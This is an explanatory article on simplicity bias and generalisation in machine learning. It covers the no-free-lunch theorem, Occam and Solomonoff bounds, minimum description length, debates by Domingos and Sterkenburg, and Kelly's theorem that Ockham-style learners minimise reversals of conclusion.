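# Simplicity bias in learning and which generalisation a learner settles on

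## Why data alone do not pick a hypothesis

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning system to settle on a simple rule when several rules fit the data it has seen. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. To build a spam filter, for example, designers label thousands of emails "spam" or "not spam" and run a program that searches for a rule matching the labels. They want the rule to work on new emails too. Success on cases outside the training data is called generalisation.

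A hypothesis is a candidate rule that maps inputs to predictions or, in a system that acts, situations to actions. Many hypotheses fit any finite set of training data, and they disagree about new cases. Philosophers since David Hume, in the eighteenth century, have argued over what could justify choosing one of them. Engineers face the same problem when a system behaves well in training but oddly afterwards, because it may have learned a different rule from the one they intended.

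### Three inputs and five labels

The difficulty appears even in a case small enough to write out in full. In *Machine Learning Foundations*, a lecture course at National Taiwan University, Lin uses a function that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns one of two labels. There are eight possible input combinations, from 000 to 111, and each can carry either label, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible functions. Lin reveals five labels. 000 and 011 get "yes" (a circle in his notation), while 001, 010 and 100 get "no" (a cross).

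One easy pattern to spot is that the label is yes whenever the number of ones is even. This parity rule gives yes for 101 and 110, and no for 111. The rule "yes if the first input is 0 and the other two match" also fits the five labels, but it gives no for all three of those inputs. Eight of the 256 functions agree with the five labels, one for each way of filling in the three missing labels.

| Unseen input | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 | f7 | f8 |
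|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 111 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Correct predictions by the parity rule | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The parity rule is f2. The bottom row adds up to 12 correct predictions out of 24, and every other way of filling in the blanks gives the same total. Whatever three predictions a learner makes, one of the eight functions agrees with all of them, three agree with two, three agree with one, and one agrees with none. A sixth label would not raise average accuracy on the inputs still unlabelled. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through the same kind of example with six labels out of eight. Four functions then remain, and any learner makes no errors under one, one error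 under two, and two errors under the last. The data exclude most hypotheses but leave the choice among the rest open, which philosophers call underdetermination.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that the result in the small example holds for any finite set of inputs. Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a compact version. Suppose there are k possible labels and every function from inputs to labels is equally likely to be the true one. Then any learner, trained on any subset of the inputs, will on average mislabel a fraction 1 − 1/k of the remaining inputs, which is half of them with two labels and nine-tenths with ten. This is because the label of one input carries no information about the label of another, so after any amount of training each possible label for an unseen input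 still has probability 1/k.

The No Free Lunch theorem applies even to perverse learners. Practitioners often choose between methods by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the training data and keep the method that makes the fewest errors on it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, considers a scientist who instead keeps the method that makes the most errors. Averaged over all functions, the two procedures perform equally well, although Wolpert acknowledges that it is hard to construct the functions on which the perverse one does better.

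The result depends partly on how errors are scored. The theorem counts errors only on unseen inputs, whereas most of learning theory also counts errors on the training inputs. It also treats every error as equally bad, and it can fail under other scoring rules. But its most important assumption is the uniform average over functions. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the sky. After a thousand years of blue skies, someone who considered all sequences of sky colours equally likely would think a green sky tomorrow as probable as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the uniform average amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything, and that Wolpert needs to justify that assumption.

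Wolpert replies that he meant the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a description of the world. He concludes that a learner does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is given. Knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to tell which learner suits them.

There is good evidence that the datasets people collect have regularities. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and of several datasets without images. Most of the label sets shrank far below their original size. This would be next to impossible if the labels had been drawn uniformly at random, because at most about one in 500,000 strings has a description 20 bits shorter than itself.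 Expecting the next dataset to be like the earlier ones is still an inductive step, and no compression experiment removes the need for it.

The argument below needs only a weaker form of the theorem, which involves no averaging. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the small case, if the true function is f7, a learner that chooses parity gets every unseen input wrong, while a learner that chooses f7 gets every one right.

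### Restrictions and preferences

Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to choose one hypothesis over another when the data do not decide. Tom Mitchell similarly defined bias in 1980, in a passage quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as any basis for the choice "other than strict consistency with the instances". Bias in this sense is not a fault, because a learner without one could only repeat the labels it had already seen.

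A learner's bias can be written as a prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before it sees data. Suppose a learner gives parity a weight of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 255 functions. Eight functions fit Lin's five labels. When the learner rescales their weights to sum to one, parity gets 255/262, or about 97 per cent. A learner that began with equal weights would give parity one eighth after the same five labels, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

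Biases take two forms. A restriction excludes some hypotheses from the start. Suppose a learner may consider only parity-type rules. Each rule chooses a subset of the three inputs, counts the ones in it, and labels by whether the count is odd or even. There are sixteen such rules, including constants, and only one fits Lin's five labels. But a restricted learner cannot learn the true rule if it lies outside the permitted set. For example, a learner limited to rules that use a single input has no hypothesis that fits the five labels, and more data cannot change that. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, argued that a program with a fixed language for its concepts cannot learn a concept that the language cannot express. They proposed letting the program extend its language.

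A preference keeps every hypothesis available but ranks some above others. The learner with half its weight on parity has a preference, so if a sixth label shows that 110 is a no, it drops parity and moves to the functions that still fit. The learner restricted to sixteen rules has no rule left that fits. In terms of priors, a restriction gives some hypotheses zero weight, while a preference gives all of them weights above zero, but unequal ones.

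Real systems combine a restriction on which hypotheses they can express with a preference among those hypotheses. A neural network is a program that computes its output through layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its design fixes which functions it can express, and the training procedure affects which of them it ends up with. The restriction is fairly weak for large networks. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews experiments in which such networks fitted even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so their good performance on ordinary data must depend heavily on a preference among the functions that fit. The paper also distinguishes a preference that only breaks ties between hypotheses with equal fit from regularisation, in which the learner accepts a worse fit to get a simpler hypothesis.

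A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards hypotheses that are simple by some stated measure. It is usually a preference, but a restriction to a small family of simple rules also counts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that a bias can come from the class of hypotheses that many standard algorithms take as an input alongside the data. It is fair to expect such an algorithm to do about as well as that class allows, but no better.

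### What "simple" can mean

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. A yes-or-no function of twenty binary inputs takes 1,048,576 bits to write as a table with one bit for each combination of inputs. The parity rule, which is one such function, can also be written in a line of code. Description length applies to a single hypothesis, though its value depends on the language.

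Kolmogorov complexity takes this idea to its limit by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Lattimore and Hutter compare a string of a million ones, which the phrase "one million ones" describes completely, with the record of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe. The complexity of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program that turns the inputs into the labels the hypothesis assigns them, and it is also a property of a single hypothesis.

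No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use compression as a stand-in. A compressed file, together with the program that unpacks it, is a description of the original, so their combined size is an upper bound on the original's complexity. Goldblum and colleagues use trained classifiers to compress labels. If a classifier gives probability 0.9 to the correct label on each of 1,000 examples with two possible labels, a standard coding method can store all the labels in about 154 bits instead of 1,000, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. Failing to compress something does not prove that it is complex, since there may be a shorter program that nobody has found.

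Capacity measures how many different labellings of data a class of hypotheses can fit. The usual measure for two labels is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the small case, the class of all 256 functions can produce any labelling of the eight inputs, so its VC dimension is 8. The sixteen parity-type rules have VC dimension 4, because they can produce every labelling of 000, 001, 010 and 100, but sixteen rules cannot produce all 32 labellings of five inputs.

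The size of the weights measures the simplicity of a single hypothesis, or more exactly of one setting of a model's weights. The common measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For example, a model might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results, with a single training case that has inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit this case perfectly, with norms of about 1.4, 2 and 5.8, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 5. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn report that for linear models of this kind with at least as many weights as examples, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method of small repeated corrections, finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm if it starts from suitable weights. In this example, the perfect fit with the smallest norm is (1, 1).

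The last measure is the number of examples needed to learn the rule. Four well-chosen labels identify any one of the sixteen parity-type rules, while a learner that allows all 256 functions needs all eight labels to be sure. In the general theory, this number is defined for a class of rules. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) sets out the standard result that it grows roughly in proportion to the class's VC dimension. The number of examples needed for a single rule is defined only for a particular learner. For example, the learner that starts with half its weight on parity needs no examples to arrive at parity and at least one to arrive at any other rule.

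The simplicity of a class of hypotheses is different from the simplicity of its members, and the difference matters because the classical error bounds depend on the capacity of the class. A class of hypotheses with short descriptions must be small, since there are few short descriptions. But as Sterkenburg points out, a small class can also consist entirely of hypotheses with very long descriptions, and arguments from capacity apply to it unchanged. A short formula also does not guarantee low capacity. The curves sin(ax) have one adjustable number, a, yet the class of all such curves has infinite VC dimension, because a large enough a makes the curve oscillate fast enough to fit labellings of arbitrarily many points.

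### Familiar cases and changed cases

Whether a simplicity bias helps depends on which new cases the hypothesis is meant to predict. Most of learning theory assumes that training cases and later cases are drawn independently from the same source. The question is then how often the chosen hypothesis, given its fit to the training cases, will err on further cases from that source. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this shared source a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and any guarantee that depends on it no longer holds if the source changes.

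A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a learner was trained on and those it later meets. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how much this can matter even in a very simple problem. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, the correct label is the first bit, and the learner picks the simplest hypothesis that fits its training data. If it trains on the eight strings that begin with 0, every label it sees is 0, and the simplest fit is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. The same learner would very likely have found the correct rule from a random selection of strings. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because even if the strings had twenty bits and the learner saw all 524,288 that begin with 0, every label would still be 0.

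Goldblum and colleagues distinguish this failure from the one in the no-free-lunch theorem. The correct rule here is short, so a preference for simplicity suits the problem well enough. But an even shorter rule also fits all the training data, and the two rules differ only on the untested half of the inputs. The learner's behaviour after a distribution shift therefore depends on which fitting hypothesis it has settled on, and its accuracy on familiar cases does not show which one that is. A rule more complex than the intended one can also fit the training data as well or slightly better, and a learner that settles on it has gone wrong for a different reason.

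## Why preferring simple hypotheses improves prediction

When new cases come from the same source as the training data, preferring short hypotheses gives a learner a guarantee about its future errors. A learner that considers enough hypotheses will find some that fit the data by luck. There are far fewer short hypotheses than long ones, so there are fewer chances for a short one to fit by luck.

### The Occam bound

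Suppose a hypothesis gives the wrong label in 5 per cent of cases. The chance that it gets 100 independent examples right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so a perfect record is good evidence that a hypothesis has a lower error rate. But if a learner tries 1,000 hypotheses that all have a 5 per cent error rate, on average about six of them will have perfect records. If it tries a million, about 5,900 will. A perfect fit is therefore weaker evidence of a low error rate when the learner has tried more hypotheses.

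In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth used similar reasoning to defend Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. Their theorem also requires the learner to run efficiently. Sterkenburg sets this requirement aside, which leaves an argument with three steps.

A hypothesis's error is the share of cases it gets wrong. If a single hypothesis has an error greater than ε, the chance that it fits all m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).

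The second step divides up the risk of being misled. Before seeing any data, the designer picks a total risk δ, say 5 per cent, and gives each hypothesis h with a description of |h| bits a share of δ × 2^(−|h|). Each extra bit halves the share. The shares add up to at most δ as long as no description is the beginning of another. This is because a string of bits produced by tossing a fair coin begins with the description of h with probability 2^(−|h|). The string can begin with at most one of the descriptions, so these probabilities add up to at most one.

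The third step finds the error at which a hypothesis's chance of a lucky fit equals its share of the risk. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−|h|) and solving for ε gives

ε = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples has an error of at most this ε.

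With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3.8 per cent for a 50-bit hypothesis and about 49 per cent for a 700-bit one, barely below the 50 per cent error rate of guessing between two equally common labels. Above roughly 1,440 bits, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is useless. With 10,000 examples, the bound for the 700-bit hypothesis falls to 4.9 per cent, so the preference for short hypotheses matters most when data are scarce.

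Real data usually contain noise, so even the best available hypothesis may make some training errors. Goldblum and colleagues use a version of the bound that allows for this: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every hypothesis is at most its training error plus the square root of (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m). With the same 1,000 examples, this limit is 18.7 per cent for a 50-bit hypothesis that gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and 49.4 per cent for a 700-bit hypothesis that gets them all right. Choosing the hypothesis with the better guarantee therefore means accepting a worse fit to the training data.

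### How Bayesian comparison penalises flexibility

A Bayesian learner compares two hypotheses by how probable each one made the data. This puts flexible hypotheses at a disadvantage even without an explicit penalty for flexibility, because the probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all possible datasets must add up to one. A hypothesis that allows for many datasets can therefore give only a little probability to each.

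Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, which gives every sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. The other is that the coin has an unknown bias p, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The probability of a particular sequence with six heads is then the average of p⁶(1 − p)⁴ over all values of p, which is 1/2,310. The data favour the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1. With nine heads, the unknown bias gives the sequence a probability of 1/110, and the data favour the unknown bias by about 9 to 1.

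| Heads in ten tosses | Which hypothesis the data favour |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | Fair coin, 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | Fair coin, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | Unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | Unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | Unknown bias, 93 to 1 |

The unknown-bias hypothesis includes values of p that fit six heads better than a fair coin does. A bias of 0.6, for example, gives the sequence a probability of about 1/837. But the hypothesis also includes biases like 0.1 and 0.95, which make six heads very unlikely and lower the average. Averaged over all values of p, the hypothesis gives each possible number of heads, from none to ten, the same probability of 1/11, or 9 per cent. The fair coin gives six heads a probability of 21 per cent and nine heads only 1 per cent.

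The size of the penalty depends on how widely a hypothesis spreads its probability. If the unknown bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the hypothesis still has one adjustable number, but six heads now favour it over the fair coin by about 1.1 to 1.

The comparison also depends on how much weight each hypothesis gets before the first toss. Giving them equal weight puts as much weight on the single value 0.5 as on all the other values together. That may be sensible for coins, since most are close to fair. In general, though, Bayes' rule favours a narrow prediction only if the data match it, and the rule does not show that narrow predictions usually come true.

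### Solomonoff's bound and minimum description length

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff combined Bayesian prediction with weights based on description length. His learner predicts a sequence of bits one at a time. It considers every source of bits whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Each source μ gets a starting weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates μ's probabilities. The learner averages the sources' predictions using these weights, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each bit.

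Solomonoff's bound limits the learner's total prediction error. The error at each step is the squared difference between the learner's probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability. If the bits come from a computable source μ, the expected total error is at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, however long the sequence is. For a source whose shortest program is 100 bits long, the limit is about 35. The expected squared error can therefore exceed 0.01, equivalent to a difference of ten percentage points, on at most about 3,470 steps.

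The proof relies on the true source being one of those in the average, with a starting weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). The learner therefore gives any sequence at least about 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that the true source gives it, so its log probability for the whole sequence is at most about K(μ) bits lower. The squared error at each step is at most half the expected shortfall in log probability at that step, measured in natural logarithms. Converting from bits to natural logarithms multiplies by ln 2, which gives the factor (ln 2)/2.

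Unlike the Occam bound, this result does not require independent examples, but it does require a computable source. No computer can run the learner exactly, because K is uncomputable. The limit also depends on the programming language. If translating programs from one language to another takes 10,000 bits, the limit in the second language could be about 3,470 higher. Sterkenburg has argued against using Solomonoff's theory to justify Occam's razor and against treating Kolmogorov complexity as an objective measure of simplicity.

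A more practical method, two-part minimum description length, treats learning as compression. It chooses the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis itself and then the data using that hypothesis. A hypothesis that makes errors can still be chosen, because the description of the data can list the exceptions. The table compares three hypotheses for 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which take 1,000 bits to write out directly. The table omits the few bits needed to state each error rate.

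| Length of hypothesis | Training errors | Bits to list the exceptions | Total message | Limit on error from the noisy Occam bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 50 | 286 | 336 bits | 18.7% |
| 200 bits | 10 | 81 | 281 bits | 27.6% |
| 700 bits | 0 | 0 | 700 bits | 49.4% |

Both methods reject the perfect fit, but they rank the other two hypotheses differently. Compression favours the 200-bit hypothesis, because its extra 150 bits reduce the bits needed for exceptions by 205. The bound favours the 50-bit hypothesis, because it has to hold for any source of data and therefore penalises length more heavily. So learners can measure simplicity in the same way and still trade it off against fit differently.

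### The bound works for any code

The derivation of the Occam bound uses only the length of each hypothesis's description, not the hypothesis's content. A designer could invent a language in which parity takes 700 bits and some irregular table of labels takes five. The bound would hold just as well in that language and would favour the irregular table. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes. He wrote that in such arguments "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis", and that any set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results.

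The limit on error depends on how many hypotheses the learner commits to considering. Suppose a researcher picks ten hypotheses before seeing the data, each of which takes 700 bits to write in an ordinary programming language. The researcher can divide the 5 per cent risk equally among the ten, whatever their length. If one of them fits all 1,000 examples, its error is at most (ln 10 + ln 20)/1,000, or about 0.5 per cent. The limit was 49 per cent when the same hypothesis was one of all those expressible in 700 bits.

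The guarantee depends on the designer choosing the description language independently of the training sample. Otherwise a learner could memorise the 1,000 labels, invent a language that describes the memorised table in one bit, and claim an error below 0.4 per cent, even though the table could be wrong about every new case. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David present a bound of this kind in their textbook and conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses", as Sterkenburg reports in a 2026 paper on regularisation.

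The philosopher Daniel Herrmann made a similar point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which chooses from small sets of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. A reply, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, argues that Herrmann did not define this algorithm properly, but agrees that the theorems do not justify Occam's razor as a guide to truth and traces that conclusion to Pearl.

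The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the best-known version of the criticism in 1999. As Sterkenburg recounts, Domingos separated two claims that are both called Occam's razor. The first is that simplicity is desirable in itself, for instance because simple hypotheses are easier to understand, which Domingos did not dispute. The second is that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler one is likely to make fewer errors on new cases. He rejected this as a general rule, because for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate there is another where the more complex one is. He argued that the theorems don't help with choosing which hypotheses to consider, and show only that someone who picks a small set in advance, and is lucky enough to find one that fits, can be confident in it.

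Domingos also raised a practical objection in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, citing evidence that methods which deliberately build more complex hypotheses usually did better than choosing the simplest one that fitted the data. He blamed this largely on measures of simplicity that ignore how the learner searched. These measures in effect assume that the learner examined every available hypothesis, when it may have examined only a few. The ten-hypothesis example shows how large the difference can be, although the hypotheses examined are harder to count in a real search, where each step depends on the data.

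Domingos was right that the Occam bound does not show that the truth is simple. The statistician Cosma Shalizi goes further in his online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016), writing that experience seems to contradict the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true. But preferring simple hypotheses could still be a good policy for a learner that does not assume they are more likely to be true.

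### Simplicity as a means to a guarantee

Sterkenburg accepts Domingos's point about the theorems and offers a more limited defence. He calls it a means-ends argument because he starts from a goal and works out what a learner must do to achieve it. The learner picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors from a given class. The goal is a guarantee that, with enough data, this hypothesis will probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the class, whatever the source of the data.

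By a theorem based on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 work, such a guarantee exists if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, δ is the accepted risk of failure and ε is the accepted gap between the chosen hypothesis and the best one. Anyone who wants the guarantee from limited data therefore has a reason to choose a low-capacity class, even if they have no view about whether the world is simple.

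The argument is about classes of hypotheses, so it does not depend on the language used to describe them. Someone could invent a language that gives one irregular table a short description, but this would not change how many labellings a class can produce. However, the argument gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis over another in the same class.

A class with low capacity also makes training errors more informative. In Lin's example with three inputs, the class of all 256 functions always contains a perfect fit, so finding one gives no information about its true error. With a small class and enough data, the training error of every hypothesis is probably close to its true error. If the class contains no good hypothesis, the learner will see a high training error and can try another class.

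The guarantee, however, is relative to the class. The error of the chosen hypothesis is the error of the best hypothesis in the class plus the gap between the two, and the theorem limits only the gap. Following the argument to its extreme would mean using a class with a single hypothesis, which has a VC dimension of zero and no gap, but that hypothesis may be wrong every time. The error of the best hypothesis depends on how well the class suits the problem, and by the no-free-lunch theorem no class small enough for the guarantee suits every problem. Sterkenburg therefore advises making the class as simple as existing knowledge of the problem allows.

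### Regularisation without assuming a simple world

Often nobody knows enough about a problem to choose a small class. Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to regularisation, where a learner gives up some fit for simplicity. He analyses structural risk minimisation, which divides a very large class into smaller ones of increasing capacity, such as polynomial curves grouped by degree. The learner then picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of the hypothesis's class.

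One objection is that the method helps only if good hypotheses come early in the series. In 2022, Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared regularisation with minimising training error alone, using one simple and one complex class of hypotheses. They proved that regularisation had a better guarantee when the data came from the simple class and a worse one when the data came from the complex class. The philosopher John Norton argues more generally that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular facts about the subject. On this view, regularisation would be justified only for someone who already believed that the problem had a simple solution.

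Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain from regularising is much larger than the possible loss. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best hypothesis first appears in the 25th class, regularisation reduces the guaranteed gap by about 44 per cent under his formula. If it first appears in the 100th, regularisation increases the gap by about 2 per cent. The guarantee gets worse only if the best hypothesis first appears in one of the last five classes. A designer who doesn't know where it lies therefore risks little by regularising.

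A small loss is not reassuring if the guarantee for the whole class was already too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg answers that the designer will probably notice and know to start again. If the learner picks a hypothesis from an early class and its training error is high, the early classes probably do not suit the problem. If it picks one from a late class despite the penalty, the order of the classes was probably wrong.

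Sterkenburg's argument relies on guarantees for a fixed amount of data, because a guarantee that holds only as data accumulate without limit would be too weak to support it. Structural risk minimisation can also guarantee that errors approach the lowest possible level as data accumulate in this way. But Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a program that memorises its training examples and answers "no" to everything else, and it has the same guarantee if the possible inputs can be numbered one by one.

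The reply to Norton works as a defence of the policy, but it compares guarantees, which are limits on how badly a learner can do. Sterkenburg points out that the limits proved by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues do not show which method learns faster on a particular problem. His own comparison does not show this either. His argument also takes the order of the classes as given and does not cover large networks that generalise well while fitting their data perfectly.

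### Are real problems simple?

Whether short hypotheses that fit the data are usually available depends on the world, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that they are, at least for the datasets people actually use. Their evidence includes the label compression described earlier. They also prove a limit on how much a classifier can compress random labels. For example, a classifier with a 1,000-bit description can almost never shorten 100,000 random yes-or-no labels by more than about 1 per cent.

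Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a preference for simplicity developed for one kind of data would be useful for another. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for pictures, but the tables had no spatial structure. The trained networks still compressed well enough for an Occam-type bound to account for most of their accuracy on new cases. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for low complexity can handle many different problems, so the no-free-lunch theorem is little obstacle in practice.

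This answers Domingos only if future problems are like the ones already studied. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related objection to compression bounds in general. The bounds give low limits on error only when the hypotheses that fit the data are short in the chosen code, so good results depend on an assumption about the problem. The objection is correct, but the assumption can be checked. Once a learner has found a short hypothesis that fits a particular dataset, the bound applies without assuming that the world is simple.

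Data may also be compressible even if the world is not simple. A textbook by Duda, Hart and Stork, which Sterkenburg cites, suggests that people tend to ignore problems on which Occam's razor fails. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that people organise and classify data as they collect them, which may help create simple patterns. If either explanation is right, a collection of standard datasets will look simpler than the full range of problems a learner might face. Damien Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the simplicity bias of common networks suits image classification but is less suited to other tasks, including learning from tables. Goldblum's networks succeeded on tables, which shows that the bias can carry over, but not that it is the best one for tabular data.

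The bounds apply only to cases from the same source as the training data. Suppose a 50-bit hypothesis and a 60-bit hypothesis both fit 1,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, their errors are at most 3.8 and 4.5 per cent, so they disagree on at most about 8 per cent of cases from that source, but they could disagree on every case from a different source.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks this makes prediction the wrong test of Occam's razor. In remarks that Sterkenburg quotes, he objects that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the source of the data. He wants an argument that simplicity helps find the true theory. His own argument, which Shalizi prefers in *Occam's Razor*, is that an inquirer who sticks to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reaches the truth more directly.

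## How a preference for simplicity affects reversals of conclusion

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) asks how a fixed preference for simplicity could help anyone find a truth that may be complex. Kelly compares a rule that always recommends the simplest available theory to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The rule seems useless as a guide to the truth because its advice is the same whether the truth is simple or complex.

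He finds the usual answers unsatisfactory. Giving simple theories more weight at the start assumes the preference that needs explaining. A learner with this preference does reach the truth eventually, because data will refute any theory that is too simple, but so does a learner with almost any other preference. For example, a learner could insist on some complicated theory for the first 1,000 observations, then switch to the simplest one that fits, and still end up with the truth.

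Kelly argues that preferring simple theories avoids needless reversals of conclusion on the way to the truth, even though it doesn't show where the truth is. He compares this to a resident of a small town who directs every lost driver to the motorway entrance without knowing where any of them are going. The advice is good for all of them, because drivers who ignore it end up on back roads and have to turn round.

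Each turn in this picture is a reversal, in which the learner drops a conclusion it has already stated in favour of another. Kelly calls this a retraction, and he also counts cases where the learner drops a conclusion without replacing it. Going from no answer to an answer does not count as a retraction.

### Two learners counting effects

Suppose a device emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals, but nobody knows how many or when. A learner must name the total. The learner succeeds if it eventually states the right number and never changes it again, even though it can never be sure that it has reached that point.

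The particles stand for what Kelly calls effects, which may take arbitrarily long to appear but stay on record once they have. For example, a scientist may want to know whether a quantity is constant, changes along a straight line or follows a curve. A slight enough slope can stay within the measurement error for any length of time, but once the measurements rule out a flat line, no later measurement can make it possible again. New causal links and particle reactions that break a supposed conservation law behave in much the same way.

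One learner, the counter, always names the number of effects seen so far. Another, the guesser, starts by saying "one". If no effect appears, the guesser must eventually switch to "none", because otherwise it would never reach the truth in a world without effects. If an effect appears after that, the guesser has to return to "one".

| What happens | Reversals by the counter | Reversals by the guesser |
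|---|---|---|
| No effect ever appears | 0 | 1 |
| One effect appears before the guesser falls back | 1 | 0 |
| One effect appears after the guesser falls back | 1 | 2 |

The guesser makes fewer reversals than the counter if the effect appears early. But if there are no effects in total, the guesser may reverse once, while the counter never does. If there is one, the guesser may reverse twice, while the counter reverses at most once.

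### The 2007 theorem

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves a general version of this result. There may be infinitely many potential effects, but only finitely many occur, and the answer is the set of those that occur rather than just their number.

In the theorem, Kelly compares records by the number of false answers, the number of reversals and the time of each reversal, without trading these off against one another. One record is at least as good as another only if it has no more false answers and each of its reversals can be matched with a separate reversal in the other record that comes at the same time or later.

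He then groups the possible worlds by how many effects are still to come, and compares learners' worst cases within each group. Comparing worst cases over all worlds would be pointless, because the number of effects is unlimited, so every learner's worst case is infinite. Computer scientists deal with a similar problem by comparing programs' worst running times on inputs of a given length.

The theorem covers every learner that reaches the truth in all possible worlds, and it involves two conditions. A learner satisfies Ockham's razor if the only answer it ever gives is the set of effects seen so far, though it may also give no answer. A learner is stalwart if, once it has stated that set, it keeps to it until a new effect appears. For any such learner, and any finite record of observations, the following are equivalent:

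1. From that record onward, the learner satisfies Ockham's razor and is stalwart.
2. From that record onward, it is efficient: at every stage, its worst case in each group of worlds is at least as good as that of any other learner that reaches the truth and has given the same answers up to then.
3. From that record onward, no such rival ever has a strictly better worst case in every group that contains any worlds.

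The comparison covers only learners that have given the same answers so far, because a learner can't change its past answers. Avoiding a reversal earlier by luck therefore doesn't offset a needless one now.

The theorem allows a learner to withhold a conclusion, and in some problems that is the best policy. Kelly describes a device that emits two kinds of particle. Two of each have appeared, and a fifth is rattling inside. A learner that drops its conclusion that there are only two of each, then guesses the fifth particle's kind, may have to reverse again when the particle comes out, whereas it would reverse only once if it waited to see the particle.

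### Proof by forcing

The proof shows that any learner that is sure to reach the truth must reverse its conclusion under some possible sequence of events. Suppose the effects seen so far form the set S, and no new ones appear. The learner must eventually state S, because S is the truth if no more effects come. Once it has done so, let one new effect appear, which is compatible with everything seen before. If nothing more appears, the learner must eventually drop S and state the larger set. Repeating this n times gives a world with n further effects in which the learner has reversed at least n times.

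A learner that satisfies both conditions drops its conclusion only when a new effect appears, so n further effects cause at most n reversals. Every learner can face n reversals, so no learner has a better worst case.

Now suppose a learner violates Ockham's razor by stating a set other than S, and no new effect appears until it returns to S. That return is one reversal. The forcing argument then adds one reversal for each of n further effects, for a total of n + 1. If no further effects appear, the learner has also given at least one false answer that an Ockham learner would have avoided.

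A learner that isn't stalwart has a similar problem. After stating S, it drops S although nothing new has appeared, which counts as one reversal. If nothing new appears for long enough, it must return to S. Each further effect can then force another reversal, so the total is again n + 1.

The number of false answers does little to distinguish the learners. If at least one effect has yet to appear, it can stay hidden until a learner has repeated its false answer any number of times, so the worst-case number of false answers is infinite for every learner.

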